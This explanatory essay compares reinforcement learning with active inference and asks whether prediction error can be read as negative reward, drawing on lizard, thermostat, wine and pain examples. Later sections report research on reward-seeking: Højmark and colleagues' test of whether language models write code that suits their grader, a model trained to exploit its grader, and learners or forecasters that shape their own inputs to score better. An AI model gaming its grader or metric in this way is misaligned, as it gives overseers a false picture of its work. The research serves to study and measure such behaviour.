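# Prediction error as negative reward: can minimising prediction error be read as maximising reward?

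## Reward, prediction error and surprise: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning and active inference are two mathematical accounts of how an agent, whether an animal or a machine, chooses what to do. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called reward at each step and acts to collect as much of it as it can over time. In active inference, the agent predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. Reinforcement learning grew out of computer science, control theory and the psychology of conditioning, while active inference grew out of theoretical neuroscience. Researchers now apply both to many of the same problems.

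Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, imagines a cold-blooded lizard that goes to warm spots when it feels cold and to cool spots when it feels hot. Its brain might run a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward is the outside temperature when the lizard feels cold, and minus the outside temperature when it feels hot. The lizard can also be described without reward, as "predicting" that its body temperature will stay constant and moving to make the prediction come true. Byrnes uses the example to argue against the second description, but the lizard makes the same moves under both.

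If every gap between the predicted and the actual temperature counts as a small penalty, then keeping the gaps small seems to be the same as maximising reward. Defining reward as negative prediction error turns a theory about prediction into a theory about reward. Whether this changes only the wording or also loses something depends on what "reward", "prediction" and "error" mean, and each has an exact definition.

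### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, divide time into steps. At step t the agent is in a state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. Once you know the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. The reward is a single number, however rich the state, and a negative reward is a penalty. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step before it escapes, and a golfer −1 for every stroke, so both do best by keeping the total as close to zero as they can.

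Agents often cannot see the state of the world directly. The lizard has to use a reading from its skin to guess whether the rock under it is in the sun. *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2025) survey of the field, therefore distinguishes the state of the world from the observation the agent receives and from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates with each observation. The textbook picture is the special case in which the observation reveals the whole state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

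The agent tries to maximise the reward it collects in the long run, which may mean giving up reward now. The usual measure is the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the lizard must cross cold ground for two steps, at −1 each, to reach a rock that gives a reward of +1 at every step from then on, while staying put gives 0. With γ = 0.9, crossing has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, so the lizard should go. With γ = 0.5, the return is −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, so it should stay. The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy.

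By textbook convention, the lizard's reward lies outside the lizard. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also place the reward there, even if the animal's body computes it, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to alter it arbitrarily. In Murphy's diagram, by contrast, the agent works out its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The textbook's states may be entirely mental, and one of its examples is the state of "having just been surprised in some clearly defined sense". The formalism therefore allows a reward that depends on a failed prediction.

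Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, a single number. Much of the field works as if the hypothesis were true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirmed nor refuted it; they worked out what a goal has to be like for it to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility:

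- The agent can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- The ranking contains no cycles.
- Mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change their order.
- Between a better and a worse option there is always some mixture exactly as good as a given option in the middle.

These four conditions are enough to give every history a utility, but not to break that utility into step-by-step rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, which requires that adding the same experience to the start of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. This factor is the discount. A ranking meets all five conditions if and only if such a reward and discount exist. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare, rather than equally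 good, fails the first condition.

### Predictions, beliefs and surprise

Active inference starts instead from the agent's model of how its observations come about. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define this generative model as a joint probability P(o, s) over observations o and hidden states s. It combines the prior probability of each hidden state with the probability of each observation given each hidden state. A belief Q(s) is the agent's probability distribution over the hidden states at a given moment.

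The sensory prediction error, or prediction error for short, is the difference between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent observed. For a number such as a temperature, the usual measure is the squared error, (o − μ)², where o is the observation and μ is the prediction. Squaring gives overestimates and underestimates of the same size equal weight, and gives large errors disproportionate weight.

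Surprise is a more general measure. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observation, −ln P(o). An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise in this sense does not imply any feeling, so a sleeping lizard or a thermostat can have high surprise if someone has specified a model for it.

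The two measures nearly coincide when the prediction is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

−ln p(o) = (o − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The first term is the squared error, scaled, and the second does not depend on the observation. (For a continuous quantity, p is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the surprise can be negative.) If the lizard predicts 35 °C with σ = 1 and the reading is 37 °C, the squared error is 4, the first term is 2, the second is 0.92, and the surprise is 2.92. While σ stays fixed, whatever lowers the average squared error also lowers the average surprise. This need not hold if σ varies. At σ = 2, the same reading has the same squared error but a surprise of only 2.11, because the wider distribution gives that reading a higher probability density.

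Using minus the surprise as a reward would include the constant in every reward. In a discounted task that never ends, this doesn't change the ranking of policies, because adding a number c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state. The constant can matter when the agent's actions decide when the task ends, since a fixed penalty per step is a reason to finish early.

Surprise has a practical drawback, which is that an agent may be unable to compute it. To find the probability of an observation, the agent has to add up the contributions of every hidden state that could have produced it, and there may be far too many. Free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute from its model and its current belief:

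F = −ln P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and the difference between them is exactly D. The agent does not need to know surprise and D separately, because their sum can be rewritten using only P(o, s) and Q(s).

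For example, suppose that in the lizard's model a rock is sunlit with probability 0.8, a sunlit rock feels warm nine times in ten, and a shaded one feels warm one time in ten. The lizard steps on a rock and it feels cold. That reading had a probability of 0.26 under the model, so its surprise is 1.35. If the lizard still believes with probability 0.8 that the rock is sunlit, its free energy is 1.86. Revising that probability to the correct 0.31 lowers free energy to 1.35. It can't fall further, because no change of belief about this rock can make the cold reading more probable under the model. If the lizard then moves to another rock that feels warm, the surprise of the new reading is 0.30.

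Walking to the second rock is an action, so explaining it by prediction error extends a theory of perception to action. *Predictive Processing and Active Inference*, a review in the *Journal of NeuroPhilosophy*, traces the theory of perception to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who described perception as unconscious inference. In its modern form, called predictive processing, the brain keeps predicting its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model. The extension to action comes largely from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his free energy principle.

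Friston's reasoning begins with survival. A living thing survives only while conditions such as its temperature and chemistry stay within narrow limits. Creatures of its kind are usually found in states within those limits, so those states are probable for it, and staying in them keeps its average surprise low. It cannot compute surprise directly, but it can lower free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting to change its observations. When the prediction is Gaussian with a fixed spread, lowering free energy through action means lowering prediction error.

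Active inference is the theory that agents choose their actions this way. It scores plans, whose outcomes have not happened yet, by their expected free energy. Reward has no special status in the theory. Sajid and colleagues treat a reward as one more observation, which a given creature may or may not prefer to others.

### Two errors with one name

In the study of learning, "prediction error" usually means something else. Niv and Schoenbaum (2008), in *Dialogues on prediction errors*, explain it with a bottle of wine. You give an old Bordeaux a 70% chance of being good, it turns out to be delicious, and you raise your estimate for the next such bottle to perhaps 85%. What drives the change is the difference between how good the outcome was and how good you expected it to be. This is the reward prediction error. In its general form it covers future reward as well, and without discounting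 it is

δₜ₊₁ = Rₜ₊₁ + V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

that is, the reward just received, plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected a moment ago. An error can thus arise before any reward does. Suppose the label makes you 99% sure of a superb wine, and then the cork crumbles in your hand and your confidence drops to 30%. You have tasted nothing, and the reward prediction error is already 0 + 0.30 − 0.99 = −0.69.

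The two errors can move together or come apart:

| Event | Sensory prediction error | Reward prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected gift | Large | Positive |
| Beer, where you expected a wine you like equally well | Large | Zero |

The second row is Niv and Schoenbaum's example. A drinker has learned that a certain label leads to red wine, and that a cold, frothy, pale liquid leads to beer, and enjoys the two equally. One day the pale liquid follows the label. Anyone would notice, but the amount and timing of the predicted pleasure have not changed, so an error that registers only amounts of reward stays at zero.

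The errors also differ in which values are desirable. A squared sensory error is best at zero, its minimum, which means the forecast was perfect. A reward prediction error can be negative or positive, and a positive one means the outcome was better than predicted. Reinforcement learning uses this error to correct estimates of value, but the agent still maximises return. A meal that arrives exactly as expected produces no reward prediction error, yet the agent still receives the full reward.

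Writers on both sides often drop the qualifier "sensory" or "reward" from "prediction error", which makes the two errors easy to confuse. Niv and Schoenbaum sum up the beer example by remarking that "an obviously surprising and unpredicted event fails to generate a prediction error". A learning theorist would find this plainly true, but someone raised on the free energy literature would find it contradictory. Likewise, "the brain minimises prediction error" and "dopamine neurons signal prediction error" sound like two findings about one quantity, but the first is about the sensory error and the second is about the reward error.

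## The argument that prediction error is a negative reward

The case for treating the sensory error, rather than the reward error, as a negative reward rests on four premises:

1. At each step, an agent's prediction errors add up to one number, e.
2. The agent's actions affect its future errors.
3. The agent selects actions because they lower the expected total of e.
4. Any number that an agent optimises in this way is a reward, with its sign reversed if the agent keeps it low.

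Therefore the agent maximises a reward, and the reward is −e.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. The first three are about the agent, and each is true of only some agents. The fourth is about the word "reward", and it is so easy to satisfy that we may learn very little from the conclusion.

### Weighing one error against another

The lizard senses light as well as heat. Suppose it predicts a body temperature of 35 °C and a light level of 500 lux, and can rest on a ledge or in a crevice. On the ledge, its temperature would be 33 °C and the light 500 lux. In the crevice, its temperature would be 35 °C but the light only 100 lux. The ledge is off by 2 °C and the crevice by 400 lux, and these errors can't be added because they are in different units.

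The surprise of a Gaussian prediction gets round this by dividing each squared error by 2σ², which removes the units. The quantity 1/σ² is the precision of the prediction, and scaling errors by it is precision weighting. If the model treats the senses as independent and every σ stays fixed, the agent can drop the constants and add up the rest:

e = Σᵢ (oᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²

Let σ be 1 °C for temperature. If σ for light is 400 lux, the ledge scores 2 and the crevice 0.5, so a lizard that keeps e low picks the crevice. If σ for light is 100 lux, the crevice scores 8 and the lizard picks the ledge. The places and the predicted values are the same in both cases, so the lizard's choice changes only because the weights differ.

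In perception, an agent can learn the weights from evidence, by finding how widely each sensor's readings scatter and giving the noisier ones lower precision. In action, the weights also determine how hard the agent works to keep an observation near its expected value. A small σ around 35 °C makes the lizard work hard to stay at 35 °C, whether or not its skin is a good thermometer. Choosing the precisions then means deciding how many lux a degree is worth, as a designer does when writing a reward function. The first premise is therefore true of any agent whose model assigns probabilities to its observations, but e resembles a reward because its weights already rank the outcomes, so it is not a raw measure of error. An agent that cannot compare warmth with light has no such weights and therefore no e.

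The sum also leaves unclear which prediction the errors are measured against. In *The lure of free energy*, Schwarz considers someone reaching for a slice of pizza. They don't believe the slice is already in their mouth, since they could then hardly find it on the plate. They need an accurate belief about where the slice is and, separately, a goal. Schwarz concludes that perception and action minimise two different quantities, by similar mathematics, and that the goal needs a source of its own. Otherwise it would be a coincidence that the states people "predict" and then bring about are mostly pleasant and good for them. If Schwarz is right, the e in the third premise is distance from a goal, and calling it prediction error adds little. Proponents of active inference respond by writing the goal into the generative model as a prior preference, so that one formula covers both perception and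 action.

### Errors that actions cannot change

Pretraining a language model is a clear case where the first premise holds and the second fails. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, its developers run it over text that people have already written and adjust its parameters to raise the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the actual tokens. That sum is minus the total surprise, so e is clearly defined. But the model's predictions don't change which token comes next in the text. Since the model can't choose easier text, it can lower its error only by predicting better.

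*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) nevertheless treats next-token prediction as a decision process and derives a reward from the ordinary training loss. To see how such a reading works, suppose the model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities. It receives a reward of 1/p if the token matches the text, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more probable, will on average change the parameters exactly as ordinary pretraining does, because the model picks the right token a fraction p of the time and the reward of 1/p cancels that factor. But each decision is a separate task. The model's choice doesn't affect what it faces next, so it never has to give up reward now for reward later.

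Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, paid a model for correct predictions directly. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and then names what comes next. It receives 1 if its answer matches the true continuation up to the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and filtered out the tokens that were easy to guess. The model made eight attempts at each position, and training strengthened the successful ones. Its accuracy in percent on held-out problems, by difficulty of the token, was as follows:

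| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The text is still fixed, but the second premise now holds within a single prediction, because each step of reasoning affects whether the final answer is right.

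The two schemes also favour different behaviour. Suppose that in some context the next token is "size" 60% of the time and "charge" 40% of the time. A model does best under the logarithmic loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It does best under the hit-or-miss reward by always answering "size", which is right 60% of the time, whereas giving each answer as often as it occurs is right only 52% of the time. Both schemes penalise prediction error, so "minus the prediction error" defines a single reward only once the measure of error is specified.

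The training method also affects performance. When Dong and colleagues gave the original model more ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics text, its score on a set of reasoning questions fell from 51.2 to 10.7. Using reinforcement pre-training instead raised the score from 51.2 to 56.3. *RLP* (2025) also uses a reward in pretraining, one that needs no separate checker and depends on the reasoning before each prediction.

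### Trained by an error, or aiming to lower it

Many predictors do affect what they will later have to predict. A system that recommends news articles learns to predict what its users will click. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve, or because the users become more predictable. The second is an example of what Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They studied when a learner would come to exploit such a change, starting with two tests small enough to leave little doubt about the answer.

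In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimises the current expected error. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step and so becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to lower the current error, almost never accepted this increase to reduce later error.

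Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners run side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often did predict above 0.5, even though the loss function had not changed.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount rate to zero, so only the current reward should count and the agent should defect. Ordinary learners did defect, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

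Q-learning, a simple method with no outer loop, keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. It also settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting condition that the researchers had chosen to make this possible. Because the agent tended to repeat its previous action, its estimates mostly reflected the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−½).

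Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without the copying step. Copying made accuracy rise faster and made both the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra change in users appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%. Below that, learners with copying changed their users less than learners without it.

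The researchers moved learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own influence. This brought behaviour close to the baseline in the two small tests but did not help on the news site. Because the researchers built the shift into the simulation, it shows that a training procedure can amplify such shifts, but not how much real readers would change.

The third premise is true of the learners in the first test if "because" means that a process selected the behaviour for lowering error, but false if it means that the learners choose actions in order to lower error. No learner computed its future errors. The copying step kept those whose predictions happened to make the next step easy. In the same way, a lizard is green because green lizards get eaten less, not because it aims to be green.

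Researchers have since studied such effects mostly under the name performative prediction, which refers to predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the usual way to formalise this, a map from a model's parameters to the data the model will receive once deployed. With this map, a forecaster can account for its own influence on the data when aiming for low error.

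Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out what such a forecaster does in a simple case. Its expected squared error combines the forecast's distance from the true probability with the unpredictability of the outcome, which is greatest at 50%. Their model can be illustrated with a drug that would help 60% of patients, where publishing a forecast moves that figure three tenths of the way towards the forecast, as a placebo effect might. A forecaster that announces 60% is exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.24. One that announces 67.5% raises the true figure to 62.25%. Its forecast is off by more than five points, but its expected squared error is lower, at about 0.238, because the outcome has become less uncertain. Tsoy and colleagues note that the general problem is a case of reinforcement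 learning, in which the forecast is the action and the population is the state. All four premises hold for this forecaster, and the total error it keeps low no longer measures its accuracy.

Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has bounded influence on the outcome, some scoring rule makes the report with the best expected score arbitrarily close to a forecast that stays accurate once announced. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are more than two outcomes.

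The same effect can distort comparisons between chatbots. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that both handle 90% of routine requests, but the better one handles 70% of difficult requests and the other 30%. The better model's replies are so good that its users go on to ask harder questions. Over two rounds, the better model succeeds on 81.1% of requests and the worse one on 86.65%. Selecting models by that score would favour the one whose users stay on easy tasks, even if no model had this as an objective.

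Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, distinguishes being trained by reward from aiming for it. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Hardly any of those thoughts were about reward, so you come to care about pizza and friends. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses the reward over doing the task when it can't have both. Training that selects for high reward need not produce one, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without building a model of the world, and adds that a similar lesson holds for losses. On this view, a model that pretraining has made excellent at prediction need not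 be trying to keep its prediction error low.

A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of a choice between two levers. A plain network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, which gives reward. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, can learn to adapt to the swap through the same kind of training. It pulls left perhaps five more times, gets no reward, and moves to the right lever, though its parameters have not changed. The training method only strengthened whatever had worked, which in this case was a procedure inside the network that tracks reward.

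This refutes any general claim that such training cannot produce agents that aim at reward, but it does not refute Turner's weaker claim that reward does not become the aim by definition. Likewise, whether an agent aims to lower prediction error depends on what the agent has learned, which you cannot determine from the loss function alone. *Two notions of a goal* adds that the question is harder for people than for a model whose training has stopped, because people learn while they act, so the two processes have to be separated within the same behaviour.

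### Some reward fits any behaviour

The fourth premise treats a reward as only a number that an agent maximises. Every agent maximises some reward in this sense, because we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the agent does what it was going to do anyway and 0 otherwise. If the agent's actions depend on its history, the reward can depend on that history too. Even a rock maximises a reward for staying put. Saying that an agent maximises some reward therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. The same construction works for prediction, since a rock keeps its surprise low under a model that gives high probability to whatever the rock will do.

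Each camp has made this objection to the other. In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue that reinforcement learning is circular because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They propose to replace reward functions with prior beliefs about the states an agent will occupy, and they show that such beliefs can reproduce any optimal policy. But a prior that can replace any reward function is as unconstrained as the reward function was, so the circularity returns. They answer that slower processes, from learning up to natural selection, shape the priors. Natural selection can shape a reward system just as well, so this answer helps only if someone works out independently which priors those processes would produce.

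In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that some of its proponents agree. He thinks a tautology can still be useful if it makes other things easier to work out. Noether's theorem, which derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry of physical laws, is also true by proof alone, and physicists depend on it.

The complete class theorem, an older result in statistics, explains why descriptions in terms of prediction error and reward can so easily be translated into each other. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for an agent with some prior probabilities over those states, so anyone who follows one acts as if they had a prior and maximised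 expected utility. The prior need not be sensible. Suppose you must forecast how likely a coin is to land heads, and your penalty is the squared error. Always answering "zero" is admissible, since nothing beats it if the coin always lands tails, but it is the best answer only for someone certain that heads will never come up.

Expected utility multiplies priors by utilities, so a change in one can be offset by a change in the other. Suppose a shadow passes over two lizards, and each would lose 1 unit of warmth by fleeing when there is no hawk. The first gives a hawk a probability of 1 in 10 and counts being caught as a loss of 45. Its expected loss is 4.5 if it stays and 0.9 if it flees, so it flees. The second gives a hawk a probability of 1 in 2 and counts being caught as a loss of only 5, so its expected losses are 2.5 and 0.5. The ratio is five to one for both lizards, and any further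 evidence about the hawk changes both ratios by the same factor, so they will always make the same choice. An observer therefore cannot tell from their behaviour which lizard thinks a hawk is more likely and which thinks being caught is worse.

Writers on active inference use this freedom. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) cites the theorem in arguing that cost functions can be treated as priors. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) goes further and argues that when a neural network in the class it studies minimises its cost function, it implicitly performs Bayesian inference under some generative model. In *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025), the general solution multiplies the prior by an exponential of minus the loss, so doubling an outcome's prior has the same effect as cutting its loss by a fixed amount. Because these equivalences are real,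 behaviour that fits a prediction account is no evidence against a reward account.

### The thermostat and the lizard

When two descriptions fit the same behaviour, one may still be easier to use. Byrnes gives the example of a mechanical thermostat, in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater when the room gets too cold. Like the lizard, the thermostat can be described as "predicting" a constant temperature. He then asks what happens if the coil sticks a little, if the heater needs a signal from both of two thermostats, if a signal from either one is enough, or if the heater can start only once an hour.

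Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a control system can work out how such changes affect the room. A sticky coil makes the temperature swing further each way. If both thermostats must agree before the heater runs, the lower setting controls the temperature, and if either is enough, the higher one does. A heater that can start only once an hour lets the temperature drift in between. To get the same answers from the idea that the thermostat predicts a steady temperature, one would first have to build a generative model of the coil and the wiring. Byrnes bets that even people who have written such models would answer by thinking about control. He makes the same complaint about the lizard, arguing that if its brain does run a reinforcement learning algorithm, describing its reward function is the direct way to say what it does.

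He also objects that the wider use of "prediction" groups together systems with different abilities. A weather-forecasting supercomputer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one. A thermostat doesn't do this, and it has no stored model that it could consult to plan ahead. Calling both of them predictors makes it easy to forget that a human cortex can forecast in this way and a thermostat's metal coil can't.

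Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, denies that the reward description of the lizard is the normal one. Nobody has established that a lizard's brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, so assuming one is no better justified than assuming active inference, and which of the two predicts the lizard better is an ordinary scientific question. Control theory suits thermostats and other machines that engineers design, but it may suit brains and trained neural networks less well. Leventov prefers active inference because it is more general. It yields a form of reinforcement learning as a limiting case when observations are unambiguous, but he says active inference is not a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

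Leventov's argument is stronger for real lizards. Byrnes assumed the reward algorithm only "for the sake of argument", so his example shows which description is more useful once you know the mechanism, and for most animals nobody knows it. Generality is a weaker reason to prefer a framework. A framework that includes its rival as a special case can fit everything the rival fits and more, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. It gains support when it correctly predicts something that the special case gets wrong.

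### Making the claim testable

Saying that an agent maximises minus its prediction error is informative if a signal inside the agent carries e, and if changing that signal, or the agent's beliefs about it, changes what the agent does. In a thermostat, you can change the signal by bending the coil. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the beliefs of language models. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader that scores the model's work rewards one style of code, while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers a different style. The other set reverses the two. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader rewards, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards.

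This gap tended to grow during one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. To check the method, the researchers tried it on a model that others had trained to exploit its grader, and found a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version. They studied reward, but the same design can also test the third premise, by changing only what an agent believes will lower its prediction error and seeing whether its actions follow.

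The description should also be shorter than the behaviour it covers. A reward function that lists the right action for every situation is as long as the behaviour and explains none of it. "Keep the room at 20 °C" uses a single number to account for the thermostat switching thousands of times. A fair comparison has to count everything each account needs, which for prediction error includes the generative model and all the precisions. Byrnes's questions about the thermostat are an informal version of this test, and the prediction account does poorly on them. It would do better than the reward account for the weather computer, because "it predicts tomorrow's weather" is a very short description.

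An account is harder to fit after the fact if we have to use it to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. The two networks pull the same lever until someone swaps the levers, and only the swap shows which of them tracks reward. A similar test for the lizard would be to raise one in an enclosure that is always cooler than its species prefers, so that it learns to predict cool, and then let it choose between a cool corner and a warm one. It should go to the warm corner if its reward is a fixed function of body temperature, but stay in the cool one if it minimises error against predictions it has learned. A defender of prediction error could still explain a move to the warm corner by saying that the lizard was born "expecting" warmth, but a lifetime of cold would have failed to revise that expectation.

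## Revising a prediction and enforcing it

Ordinary expectations change with evidence, unlike those of a lizard that still "expects" warmth after a lifetime of cold. For example, a nurse changes the dressing on a patient's leg wound every morning. The pain was about 7 out of 10 the last few times, so the patient expects 7 tomorrow. She would like it to be 2, and she has tablets that might reduce it to that if she takes one in time.

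Either number could serve as μ in the squared error, (o − μ)². Suppose μ is 2 and the pain, o, is 7, so the error is 25. The patient can bring the error to zero by raising μ to 7, which takes no effort and leaves her in as much pain as before. She can also do it by taking a tablet before the next visit, so that o falls to 2. The formula doesn't determine which number should change.

### Direction of fit

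In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by crossing out "butter". Crossing it out would be the right correction for the detective if he had written "butter" when the man bought margarine.

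Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change (mind-to-world), whereas when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change (world-to-mind). The patient's 7 works like the detective's list, and her 2 works like the shopper's.

Shea (2013), in *Perception versus action*, applies the distinction to predictive processing. He accepts that perceiving and moving can be instances of one mathematical problem, but argues that the brain uses the solution differently in each. In perception it keeps adjusting its expectations to fit the input, whereas in a motor task it keeps a goal state fixed and works out how to reach it. An error against an expectation can therefore disappear without the agent acting, but an error against a goal state remains until the agent acts. In Shea's example, if the body has a goal state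 for blood sugar, a hungry animal can't get rid of the error by coming to expect low blood sugar, and has to eat.

Control engineers would call Shea's goal state a set point. When the boiler is broken, 20 °C is a bad forecast for the living room, but it may still be the right setting for the thermostat. Someone can change the set point by turning the dial, but the room's failure to reach 20 °C doesn't change it.

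Active inference explains movement with "predictions" of this kind. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes how the brain predicts the signals that the body would send if the movement were already complete, and reflexes contract the muscles until the signals match. When the patient reaches for her tablets, the "prediction" is that her hand is already on the packet. When she then reaches for a glass of water, the predicted position changes only because she now wants something else.

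Shea left open what makes the brain revise one prediction and enforce another. The usual answer is precision. If a prediction μ has precision a and a reading o has precision b, and both are Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

(aμ + bo) / (a + b)

With equal precisions, a patient who predicted 2 and felt 7 would revise her prediction to 4.5. If the prediction were 99 times as precise as the reading, she would revise it only to 2.05, leaving nearly all of the error for action to remove. But she would still be learning, and after 99 mornings of feeling 7 her prediction would reach 4.5. A very precise prediction therefore still changes, but slowly. It becomes a true set point only if its precision is infinite or something prevents the evidence from updating it.

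Shea's question then becomes what sets the precision. According to *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, higher-level predictions about the best way to reduce error determine whether the system revises its model or acts. This can't fully explain the patient's case, because expecting 7 is the easiest way to reduce her error and something has to count against it. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* says that feelings help shift precision from one prediction to another as the situation changes. That may well be right, but then what the patient feels about the pain determines which error she acts on, and a feeling that does this is much of what people ordinarily mean by a desire.

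### Worley's theory of values

In a 2019 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Gordon Worley used stubborn predictions to build a theory of human values. Worley wanted the theory to be precise enough to help people build AI systems that respect those values. It treats the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which predicts its own input and sends a positive signal when its prediction error is low and a negative one when it is high. On this theory, "good" and "bad" are people's names for how those signals feel as they move up the hierarchy, and mixed feelings arise when some control systems succeed while others fail.

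Worley argued that comparing an input with a reference value is about the simplest thing a control system can do with it, so anyone who traces good and bad feelings to something more complex should explain why this comparison isn't enough. Worley also drew on meditation, in which every experience had seemed to have a positive, negative or neutral tone, as Buddhist psychology teaches. Finally, researchers could in principle measure prediction errors in neurons, whereas inferring people's values from their behaviour, as others were trying to do, requires a lot of guesswork about what goes on inside them.

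Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, broadly accepted the observation from meditation but not the conclusion Worley drew from it. He argued that the observation fits a brain made of many thermostat-like controllers, which can signal how far they are from their targets without predicting anything.

The patient is also a problem for the theory. Worley wrote that familiar things feel good by definition because they are easy to predict, but the dressing change hurts even though few things are more familiar to the patient. Worley replied to such cases that some predictions update slowly or never, because evolution has fixed them at values that help people survive. A body can therefore go on "predicting" comfort through weeks of pain. Much of the brain does not learn freely from its errors, although the neocortex may.

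Another commenter replied that this stretches the word "prediction" too far. The commenter's view was that a model of the future is a prediction if we adjust it to fit reality, and an intention if we adjust reality to fit it. By that definition, a control system that changes the world because it can't change its "prediction" isn't predicting. Worley was happy to say "set point" instead, and later added that the theory increasingly looked like one about "just generic homeostatic control systems", which keep some quantity steady.

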